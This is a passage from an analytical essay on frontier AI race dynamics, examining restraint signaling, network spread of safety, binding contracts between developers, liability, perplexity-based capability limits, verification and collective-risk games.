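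The low estimate also affects what rivals can infer from the delay. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, studies how developers show others that their work is likely to benefit society, and argues that a statement of ethical commitment cannot be a signal by itself. It becomes one only if there is a reliable difference in behavior between companies that make the statement and those that do not. This depends partly on how easily a company could fake the signal. A careless company can afford to send a cheap signal, but a careful one may not survive sending an expensive one.

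If the delay really sets Anthropic back only a few days, a careless company could have accepted it too. Investors did not treat it as a great sacrifice either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have thought that caution would be profitable in the long run. Moving over 100 skilled people may well have been the greater sacrifice. A rival can't easily check that move from outside, but the evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm it.

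### Do calls to slow down serve the leader?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the company asking for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's main question is whether the industry should police itself at all, which is a fair question even if Amodei is sincere. After the September statements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition.

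The two-company game shows why an appeal cannot settle this. At a setback risk of 0.3, a company's expected total depends on its rival as follows:

| Company's own conduct | Rival Unsafe | Rival Safe | Value of persuading the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5.4 | 59.0 | 53.6 |
| Unsafe | 47.6 | 85.1 | 37.5 |

A company has a lot to gain from persuading its rival to slow down, whether it is careful or intends to keep racing. Both kinds of company would publish the same essay urging restraint, so a rival that reads it learns almost nothing about which kind wrote it and would be right to ignore it. Companies also already want influence, whereas Jaques's agents needed a designer to reward them for it. The difficulty is giving the rival a reason to respond.

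Sacks's dare was a good test because he asked for action. Anthropic partly met it by adopting a delay on its own, before any law required one. But the experimental delay is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants everyone to observe. A sceptic could reasonably say that Anthropic has so far taken the steps that disadvantage it least, though Anthropic could reasonably reply that larger steps would put it behind less careful rivals, as the race models predict.

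### When does a well-connected developer's restraint spread?

The prediction changes if some developers are much better connected than others. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the race model of Han and colleagues on a network. Each developer is always Safe or always Unsafe, races separately against each of its neighbours, and adds up its earnings from all these races. From time to time, a developer compares itself with a random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour's conduct the more the neighbour earns.

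On a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as when everyone raced everyone. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, Unsafe conduct was much less common in the range of risks where there is a dilemma.

The study's own parameters help explain this. With a large prize, a speed of 1.5 and a setback risk of 0.5, each race pays roughly the following per round, ignoring ordinary income:

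- 50 to each of two Safe developers
- 75 to an Unsafe developer against a Safe one, which gets nothing
- 37.5 to each of two Unsafe developers

A Safe hub with 20 neighbours, only four of them Safe, earns 200. An Unsafe developer with two neighbours can earn at most 150, so it will tend to copy the hub even though the hub is losing most of its races. As more neighbours copy it, the hub's earnings climb towards 1,000. An Unsafe hub may start with 1,500, but its earnings fall to 750 as others copy it and race too.

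The hub's advantage comes from the number of races it is in. If earnings are divided by the number of neighbours, the Safe hub earns 10 per race while the small racer earns up to 75, so nobody would copy the hub. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that dividing earnings this way removed nearly all the benefit of an uneven network.

They also fixed some developers as permanently Safe, starting with the best connected. In a race for an early prize, safety rose sharply once the fixed developers included the hubs. In a very long race, fixing one developer out of 1,000 at the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population Safe. This happened even at low risks, where developers would have earned more from Unsafe work.

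This seems too hopeful for frontier AI. The leading companies nearly all compete with one another, so they are closer to the evenly connected populations, where the network made little difference. The model's developers also differ only in their level of safety, so that is what they copy when they copy a success. A company trying to repeat Anthropic's success could copy its precautions, but it could equally copy its speed or its products. The result may fit better further from the frontier, where many smaller developers watch a few large ones.

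Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how competition for staff can also spread restraint. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" gives rivals a reason to respond, because they lose people if they don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead rivals about what matters to recruits. Staff are also more likely to reward practices they can see, and a rival can copy those without changing its pace.

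Influence also spreads racing. Amodei admits that a leading company can pull others upward more strongly but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy therefore leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as on safety. A product launch that makes rivals release their own models sooner would earn a high influence reward under Jaques's formula. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, such a launch would cancel the benefit of Anthropic's training delay if it sped up the field by only about three days.

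Chinese developers do not seem to have responded to any of this. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way. Lifland and the AI Futures Project favour pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown, partly because the pause would show China that the United States is serious. A long pause would be much harder to fake than a six-week delay to one training run. The United States would also lose much more if China kept going, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

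## Contracting: binding transfers, verification and parties who do not sign

A developer that slows down to set an example has to hope its rivals will follow. With a contract, it can promise to slow down only if they do too, and collect money from any that break the agreement. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) tested such contracts among learning agents in Harvest, Cleanup and three other games.

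### How agents sign a contract

Their contract is a rule that moves reward between agents based on the state of the game and each agent's actions. The other agents receive whatever one agent pays, so the payments add up to zero. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract, which may include a payment on signing, and every other agent accepts or rejects it. If any agent rejects it, they all play the ordinary game without a contract. If all accept, they can still act as they like, but the contract changes the rewards they receive.

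For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma might agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. One player's rewards are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

Without the contract, a player gains 1 point by defecting, whatever the other does. The contract makes cooperating better by half a point, and any transfer above 1 point would also make cooperating the better choice. Both players want to sign because they get −1 each with the contract and −2 each without it.

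A contract works because it combines a transfer of reward with a binding commitment, and two simpler arrangements help to show why it needs both. With gifting, an agent can give some of its reward to another at any step but cannot bind itself to do so. A player in the prisoner's dilemma might want to offer 1.5 for cooperation, but a selfish player will keep the reward once the other has cooperated. Gifting therefore leaves the game's equilibria unchanged. In the other arrangement, agents can bind themselves to an action but cannot transfer reward. No selfish agent in Cleanup would commit to cleaning, because it would give up apples for nothing. Most promises by AI developers include neither a transfer nor a binding commitment.

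### The theorem

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, contracts can solve any social dilemma. Their result concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each agent's policy is its best reply from every state of the game, not only the first. This requirement rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.

The theorem covers any Markov game in which agents see the full state. Let R be the largest reward an agent can get in one step and γ the discount factor, so that R/(1 − γ) is the most it can earn in the whole game. If one agent can propose any contract with payments up to that size, then in every subgame-perfect equilibrium the agents earn the largest total reward that the group could achieve. The proof has four steps:

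1. Let Vⱼ be what agent j would earn without a contract. It rejects any contract worth less to it than that. If W is the largest total the group can earn, the proposer can therefore get at most W minus the sum of the others' Vⱼ.
2. The proposer can reach this maximum. It offers a contract under which any agent that departs from the best joint plan pays R/(1 − γ), so none departs. On signing, each of the others also pays the proposer everything it stands to gain.
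3. A contract that led to a smaller total would leave less for the proposer, so it does not offer one.
4. The others gain nothing by accepting, so they might refuse. But the proposer could then leave them a tiny gain, and they would accept. However small this gain is, the proposer would do better with a smaller one, so it has no best offer and the refusals cannot be part of an equilibrium.

The proposer therefore captures the whole gain from cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can require the other player to transfer 1 point on signing. This leaves the proposer with 0 and the other player with −2, which is what the other player would get without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues think this does not matter in many settings, such as coordinating a fleet of robots, but is clearly unfair in others. They suggest that a designer could limit the size of transfers, though this might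 reduce the group's total reward.

### What the theorem takes for granted

A contract that charges for an action needs someone who can observe that action. The theorem relaxes this slightly, since observing states is enough if every deviation from the plan leads to a state that reveals who deviated. In Cleanup, polluted water shows that some agent failed to clean but not which one, so a contract there has to count each agent's cleaning.

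The theorem also requires a rich enough set of contracts, in which the proposer can attach a transfer to every action in every state. Lawyers can only write terms for conduct they can describe in advance, so developers could shift their effort to whatever the terms leave out.

Only one agent may make offers. If two agents can, the group may end up with less than the maximum, because an agent may use its own contract to strengthen its bargaining position for when the other proposes. No AI company or state has the sole right to make take-it-or-leave-it offers to the rest.

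The contract takes effect only if every agent consents, so no agent can stay out and profit from the others' restraint.

Agents in the game cannot break a contract, because the contract changes their rewards directly. An agent that owes 1.5 immediately loses 1.5 from its reward. A company, however, can refuse to pay, go bankrupt or spend years in court, and no court can force a powerful state to pay.

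### Contracts in the orchards

The experiments used groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents. Besides Harvest and Cleanup, the agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a traffic game in which cars on a merging road delay an ambulance. Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts against ordinary selfish training, gifting, and joint training, in which a single program controls all the agents and maximizes their total reward.

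In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes, while selfish and gifting agents did not. Cleanup with four or eight agents was harder. Agents trained in the standard way had to learn how to respond to contracts while learning which ones to propose, and they often settled on a poor contract. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages, in which agents first practised under random contracts and then, with their play fixed, learned which contracts to propose and accept.

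After this training, groups with contracts did at least as well as joint training in Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game, and often much better. This was partly because one program struggles to choose actions for many agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish agents did best. Two agents on a wide map rarely get in each other's way, so they had little need for a contract. In the public goods game, joint training beat the two-stage method but not the standard one.

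The researchers chose in advance which action each contract would price, so the agents only had to find the right amount. In Harvest, the action was taking an apple with fewer than four others nearby, priced at up to 10 points. In Cleanup, it was removing a piece of waste, priced at up to 0.2 points. The veto was also weaker in training than in the theorem, because the program drew two agents at a time and counted only their votes. The experiments are therefore good evidence that binding payments work once someone has identified the right conduct to price, but they provide little evidence about how a large group would identify it or reach unanimous agreement.

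### How large a transfer would stop a racer?

Suppose the two companies in the race agree that an Unsafe company pays its rival. The following calculations are new and again use expected totals for companies that are always Safe or always Unsafe, at a setback risk of 0.3. With an expected transfer of 43, they are:

| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59.0 | 5.4 + 43 = 48.4 |
| Unsafe | 85.1 − 43 = 42.1 | 47.6 |

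Safe is now the better choice whatever the rival does. The smallest transfer with this effect is about 42. Both companies would sign, since each expects 59 under the contract and 47.6 if they race. The company that proposes the contract could charge the other up to 11.4 on signing.

A fine of the same size would also deter both companies, but a careful company whose rival raced would still be left with 5.4. The transfer compensates it, which matters most when detection is poor. Suppose an inspector catches only some Unsafe companies, and a company that is caught forfeits everything. To make Safe the better choice against an Unsafe rival, the inspector has to catch about 89% of offenders if the money goes to the state, but only 50% if it goes to the rival. But paying the rival means each company profits when the inspector finds against the other, so it has a reason to make false accusations.

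An Unsafe company that suffers a setback has no money to pay with. If the risk of a setback is 0.3, the company can pay only 70% of the time, so the payment due on success has to rise from 42 to about 60. A lone Unsafe winner takes in about 122 on average and could afford the larger payment.

For other levels of risk p, the sum due on success is 68 − 5.4/(1 − p), which never exceeds 62.6. A contract that requires a successful Unsafe company to pay 63 would therefore deter companies even if they disagreed about the risk. It would have to charge the full sum even for a single Unsafe round, because one is enough to win by half a step.

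### Liability and companies that cannot pay

The company can manage the sum because it is due when the company succeeds, whereas liability for accidents is due after something has gone wrong. If a setback bankrupts the company, a contract that requires payment only after a setback recovers no money and does not deter anyone.

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay the damages. A company worth 100 with a 10% chance of causing 1,000 of harm imposes an expected loss of 100 on others, but expects to pay only 10. The larger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of the harm the company takes into account. This seriously limits how much liability can reduce catastrophic risk from AI, though liability could still discourage smaller accidents.

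One answer is for each company in the race to deposit 43 with a third party beforehand and forfeit it if the third party finds any Unsafe conduct. A setback could not reduce the deposit. But a company's income over a whole race is only about nine if both are Safe, so it would have to borrow most of the deposit or raise it from investors. Another answer is compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect. But insurers would have trouble setting a premium for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and none could pay for the worst ones.

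### Why a voluntary commitment can beat punishing everyone

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, extend the race model from their earlier papers by letting developers choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before the race starts, two developers can commit to being Safe. The commitment holds only if both agree, and committing may slightly reduce a developer's payoff. A developer that commits and then plays Unsafe loses speed as a punishment. One that declines to commit can race openly without punishment.

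In one version, the betrayed partner carries out the punishment and also loses some speed. In the other, an outside institution such as the European Union carries it out. The system depends on developers who play Safe with partners who have committed and Unsafe with those who have not.

Commitments help in the range where there is a dilemma because a developer with a conditional commitment races against anyone who refuses to commit. With a large prize and an Unsafe speed of 1.5, unconditionally Safe developers lose every race against an Unsafe one, so they spread only if the setback risk exceeds 0.78. A conditionally committed developer gets the same payoff as a refuser when the two meet. When it meets another committed developer, both get the payoff of mutual safety, which is higher than that of mutual racing once the risk exceeds 0.33. Safe conduct therefore has the advantage above a risk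 of 0.33, provided that punishment deters cheats and committing costs nothing.

Cheats commit and then race anyway, at a speed of 1.5 against the punisher's 1. If punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, the punisher wins because it moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5. If punishment slows both by 1, the punisher stops and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive in the second case.

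Below a risk of 0.33, where developers earn more from racing, punishers who can sanction anyone may still take over. If developers can refuse to commit, those who race openly take over instead. Commitments therefore work better than universal punishment at both levels of risk, without anyone having to measure the risk first. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing, though a weaker penalty made Safe conduct less common in the dilemma range.

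The model leaves out the public, and the freedom to refuse is harder to defend if a setback could hurt them. The model also has only two developers per race. With more, if a group refuses to be Safe until everyone commits, any one developer can restart the race by refusing.

### Do AI companies have contracts with one another?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control requested in the Accord: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the Accord creates no new legal requirements.

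Trump described his AI "constitution" as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The Accord is not a contract in the sense of the orchard experiments. A company that breaks it owes the others nothing, and the controls described do not require anyone to slow down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar objection to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. That seems right about deterrence, but auditors without penalties of their own could still supply the evidence that a later contract or law would need.

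### Would a contract to slow down be legal?

Even public statements have led to a lawsuit. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in a federal court in California on September 18. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they endorsed Amodei's essay on September 12, and that the agreement makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

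The plaintiffs have to show that a series of public statements amounted to an agreement, whereas a contract requiring a company to pay its rivals if it goes too fast would itself be an agreement. US antitrust law is especially strict about competitors agreeing to limit what they produce. Courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so the company that owed the money could refuse to pay, and the contract would lose the binding force that distinguishes it from gifting.

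Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them. According to ABC News, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and argues that companies can hold safety talks without one.

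People who disagree about antitrust exemptions for AI developers may have different kinds of agreement in mind. Companies that compare safety tests or warn each other about incidents can still compete, and probably need no exemption. Companies that agree on a maximum pace do restrict competition, even if they have a good reason. A broad exemption would also let them discuss prices or how to keep out newcomers. It would be safer for the government to set the pace limit itself, with advice from the companies, or to approve and publish a specific agreement. Under either arrangement, the government could also enforce the limit.

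### What should a contract limit?

The researchers could choose which apples to charge for because they knew what depletes an orchard. Developers have not agreed on an equivalent measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes one that developers could track, which is how well their models predict text.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

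*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would commit to a limit based on perplexity and other measures, and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit.

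On November 30, OpenAI adopted the idea of limits on AI capability that can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Such a limit could be a variable in a contract, but *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

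Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic four days later with the company's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems, so it misses what the later stage adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article, which compares loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability:

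| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding any loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability despite having nearly the same loss, with their index rising from 130 to 133 and then 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

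Kaplan's other two objections are that developers could change the score by adjusting the training setup or the test format, and that a limit would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A contract that attaches payments to only one way of getting ahead encourages developers to shift their effort to the others.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 900 on the same text. A model that splits the text into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.72 and looks much closer to a limit. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would also need to use the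 same test text. Each company now uses its own measurement code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, according to oaoage.

Loss can still be useful despite these problems. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers it a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on several measures would also be harder to evade than a limit on one. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. But the parties would have more to argue about with each extra measure, and a contract must make clear whether someone has exceeded the limit.

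### Can anyone verify compliance?

Large data centres use a great deal of power and are hard to hide, and an inspector can count the chips in them. It is harder to check what the chips are doing. A cap on computing power also becomes looser as algorithms improve. If developers learn to do the same training with a third of the computation, the cap allows a run that is effectively three times as large.

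To learn more, an inspector has to work inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of its own risk teams so they can monitor such figures.

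When METR reviewed AI-driven research at Anthropic in October, Anthropic made redactions, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. A contract could be verified in the same way. The inspector would tell the other parties only whether a company had complied, so nobody would have to reveal its methods to a rival. All parties would have to accept the same inspector, and none could have the power to dismiss it.

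Confidentiality is probably an easier problem than interpreting the evidence. METR also reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Even an honest inspector with full access might therefore be unable to say whether AI had sped up research by more than an agreed amount. With a payment of 60 at stake, the accused company would dispute every doubtful finding. Contracts would be more reliable if they covered clear yes-or-no questions, such as whether a training run started before an agreed date or a model went into use before its safety tests were complete.

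Verification is even harder between states, because an inspector inside a laboratory might also spy. States may have to start with what they can check from outside or by counting hardware, but they would learn little from this about how careful the other side is.

### Companies and states that do not sign

A refusal in the orchard cancels the contract. In AI, some developers could bind themselves while others carry on. The payoffs for three companies, again at a setback risk of 0.3, show how tempting it is to stay out when two have signed:

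| Situation | Each signatory | Third company |
|---|---|---|
| All three Safe | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| Signatories Safe, third company Unsafe | 1.3 | 80.8 |
| All three Unsafe | 31.7 | 31.7 |

If the two signatories stay Safe whether or not the third company signs, the third more than doubles its payoff by refusing. The signatories would then regret the contract, because they would be far better off racing. If the contract takes effect only when all three sign, the third company gets 36.3 by signing and 31.7 by refusing, so it signs.

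A company that sees less danger may prefer the race even then. If it thinks there is no risk, it expects 45.3 when all three race, so it wants at least 9 more to join. The other two gain 9.2 between them from its signature and could just about pay that. But companies would then have a reason to understate how worried they are.

Treaties use conditions of this kind. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some of them never have. The rule protects each state from being the only one bound, but it also lets any of the 44 block the treaty. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed fewer ratifications and restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out less attractive. Denying advanced chips to countries outside an AI treaty could have a similar effect.

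For companies within one country, a licence serves the same purpose as a contract and avoids several of its problems. The government alone proposes the terms, no company can veto them, and a developer that refuses them loses its permission to operate instead of gaining a lead. The government could also require a deposit or insurance. However, the requirements may be too strict or may favour companies that can afford lawyers. The United States does not seem close to introducing licensing. The Accord mentions possible future laws, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

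A licence does not bind developers in a rival state. According to ABC News, Amodei's September essay ranks three possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. The most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side its deterrent.

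The comparison is encouraging about motives, since enemies did sign those treaties when both feared the alternative. But under a missile cap, a little cheating does not endanger either side, because a few extra missiles do not win a war. In a race where half a step decides who gets the prize, a little cheating could be enough to win. A speed limit would be easier to agree on if a narrow lead were worth less than the race models assume, or if inspectors could detect a breach before it produced a lead.

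For now, the obstacle comes earlier, because in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). No Chinese developer signed the Accord. American companies that bound themselves to a strict limit would therefore have to decide how far behind the Chinese developers are, and add a contract condition releasing themselves from the limit if that gap closed.

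## Irreversible loss: cooperation without repeated trials

Developers can renegotiate an agreement that works badly, as long as its failure leaves them able to try again. Agents in the orchard always could, because the simulator replaced the apples at the end of every episode. This is the basis of an argument against expecting their cooperation to transfer to AI:

1. Agents in Harvest learned to protect the orchard only after it had collapsed many times, and each collapse was followed by a reset.
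2. A catastrophe from AI may allow no reset.
3. Developers therefore cannot rely on any cooperation that has to be learned from collapse.

### Does the argument hold?

In the Harvest game, the twelve agents that Perolat and colleagues trained stripped their orchard hundreds of times before their harvests recovered. These agents could learn only from rewards, whereas an AI developer can read about a danger and plan for it.

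Whether a reset is possible after an AI accident depends on the accident. People can repair the damage when an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, but they might get no second attempt after losing control of a very capable AI. The argument requires only that some irreversible accidents be plausible, and the leaders of several developers say they take such accidents seriously.

The usual reply is that developers can learn from smaller incidents, simulations and other industries. OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face did help persuade Amodei that AI development should slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, so a near miss may have been enough to bring them to an agreement. But an incident warns of a catastrophe only if the two have similar causes and somebody notices the incident. The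 absence of incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if each new model carried a 14% risk of catastrophe, developers would have about a 5% chance of releasing 20 models without a catastrophe.

Simulations let people make mistakes safely, but they don't change anyone's incentives. In a climate negotiation experiment reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), students played five practice rounds before the one that counted. When they knew exactly how much effort would prevent a simulated catastrophe, eight of ten groups prevented it on the first real attempt. When the required effort was very uncertain, no group reached safety, despite the same practice.

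AI developers can adopt methods from other industries, such as accident investigation and confidential incident reporting. Aviation developed many of these after crashes, and the industry survived all of them. AI developers can use the methods without repeating the crashes, but they can't use aviation's records to predict how an AI system will fail.

The argument is therefore sound, but it shows only that people can't rely on learning to cooperate from a catastrophe. They may still be able to work out how to cooperate beforehand.

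### When there may be no next round

Repetition also supports cooperation even when no collapse occurs. A developer that expects to deal with its rivals again has a reason to cooperate, because they can retaliate if it doesn't, but it loses this reason in the last round.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a game in which players take turns deciding whether to give up something to help another. In the last round, a selfish player gains nothing by helping, so nobody helps. In the round before, players know that nobody will help in the last round whatever they do now, so helping again brings no later benefit. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so nobody helps at any point in the game.

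Cooperation can survive if the players don't know which round is the last. Suppose two players repeatedly earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5. Suppose also that each stops cooperating for good once the other defects. A player who defects gains 2 extra points now and loses 2 in every later round. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the expected later loss is 2δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation holds only if δ is at least 0.5. If a single defection brought 20 extra points, δ would have to be at least about 0.91. When the next round is very valuable, suspecting that it is the last can therefore end cooperation.

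Human cooperation does not unravel completely in finitely repeated games. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier in the games each day for several days, then settled after about a week. About 40% of the players kept cooperating even when it hurt them. This is encouraging, but none of the games ended in lasting damage.

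Language models vary a great deal in whether they cooperate in a known last round, and their conduct in earlier rounds evidently does not predict what they will do in it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games with a known end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10–20% for people. A smaller model in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) contributed more to a group when the end was uncertain, but usually kept contributing in a last round it knew about.

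In AI, the last round would be the point at which one developer gains a lead so large that its rivals can no longer retaliate. A developer that thinks it is close to that point has less to fear from a damaged reputation or a broken truce. Nobody knows whether the race has such a point or is perpetual, so agreements that depend on later retaliation are likely to weaken as developers come to believe that the point is near. A deposit that a developer has already paid avoids this problem because it does not depend on later retaliation.

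### A game with one shared loss

Harvest is a poor model of a danger that strikes once. A closer one is the collective-risk dilemma, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised to study climate change. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a version with these rules:

- Six players each start with 40 units.
- In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then sees what everyone contributed.
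- If the pool reaches 120, each player keeps whatever it did not contribute.
- If the pool falls short, all six lose everything they have left with probability p.

An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. Suppose the contributions add up to exactly 120 and one player's part is x. That player keeps 40 − x. If it contributes less, the group misses the target, so it might as well contribute nothing, which leaves it with 40 units with probability 1 − p. It has no reason to switch if

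40 − x ≥ 40(1− p), or x ≤ 40p.

Six players who each contribute at most 40p can raise at most 240p, which reaches 120 only if p is at least one half. In that case, everyone contributing 20 is an equilibrium.

Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium whenever p is below 1. If the other five players contribute nothing, a lone contributor can raise at most 40 units, which is too little to protect anyone and only reduces what that player keeps if the group is lucky. A higher p therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

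The same payoffs determine how confident a player must be that the others will contribute. Suppose each player decides in advance to contribute either 20 or nothing. Contributing is worthwhile if the chance that all five others contribute is at least (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.9 the threshold is 11%, so if the five decide independently, each must be about 64% likely to contribute. At p = 0.6 the threshold rises to 67%, and each must be about 92% likely to contribute.

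The game leaves out any prize for being first. Suppose that whoever contributes least also wins 100 units, which players split if they contribute equally. If everyone contributes 20, each player ends with 36.7, while a player who contributes nothing instead expects 140(1 − p). Everyone contributing 20 is therefore an equilibrium only if p is at least 0.74. This game models catastrophe better than the two-company race does because all players share the loss, but the race better represents the temptation to get ahead.

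### What people did when the target was clear

Huynh and colleagues note that in Milinski's original experiment with people, half of the groups raised enough money when the risk was 0.9, and none did when it was 0.1. Failure at low risk makes sense, because the target was not worth reaching. But half the groups failed at a risk of 0.9 even though each player would have kept 20 units if everyone had contributed an equal share, compared with an average of 4 if nobody had contributed.

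Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn to do better by playing again. That may well be right, but a group can't play again after an irreversible loss.

*Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) explains how a population could come to cooperate under this kind of risk. In its model, people form random groups, contribute either a fraction c of their wealth or nothing, and copy others who do better. If fewer than M members of a group contribute, everyone in it loses everything with probability r. Contributing helps the contributor only if the group would otherwise be one short, so it raises their expected wealth only when the chance of that exceeds c/r.

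For groups of six that need three contributors, with c = 0.1, this condition gives:

| Risk of loss | Share of contributors needed for cooperation to spread | Share at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% |
| 0.25 | Cooperation dies out | 0% |

Santos and Pacheco also found that chance and copying errors can carry a small population over the initial barrier, and that small groups cooperate more than large ones. They suggest tackling climate change through many local agreements instead of one global one.

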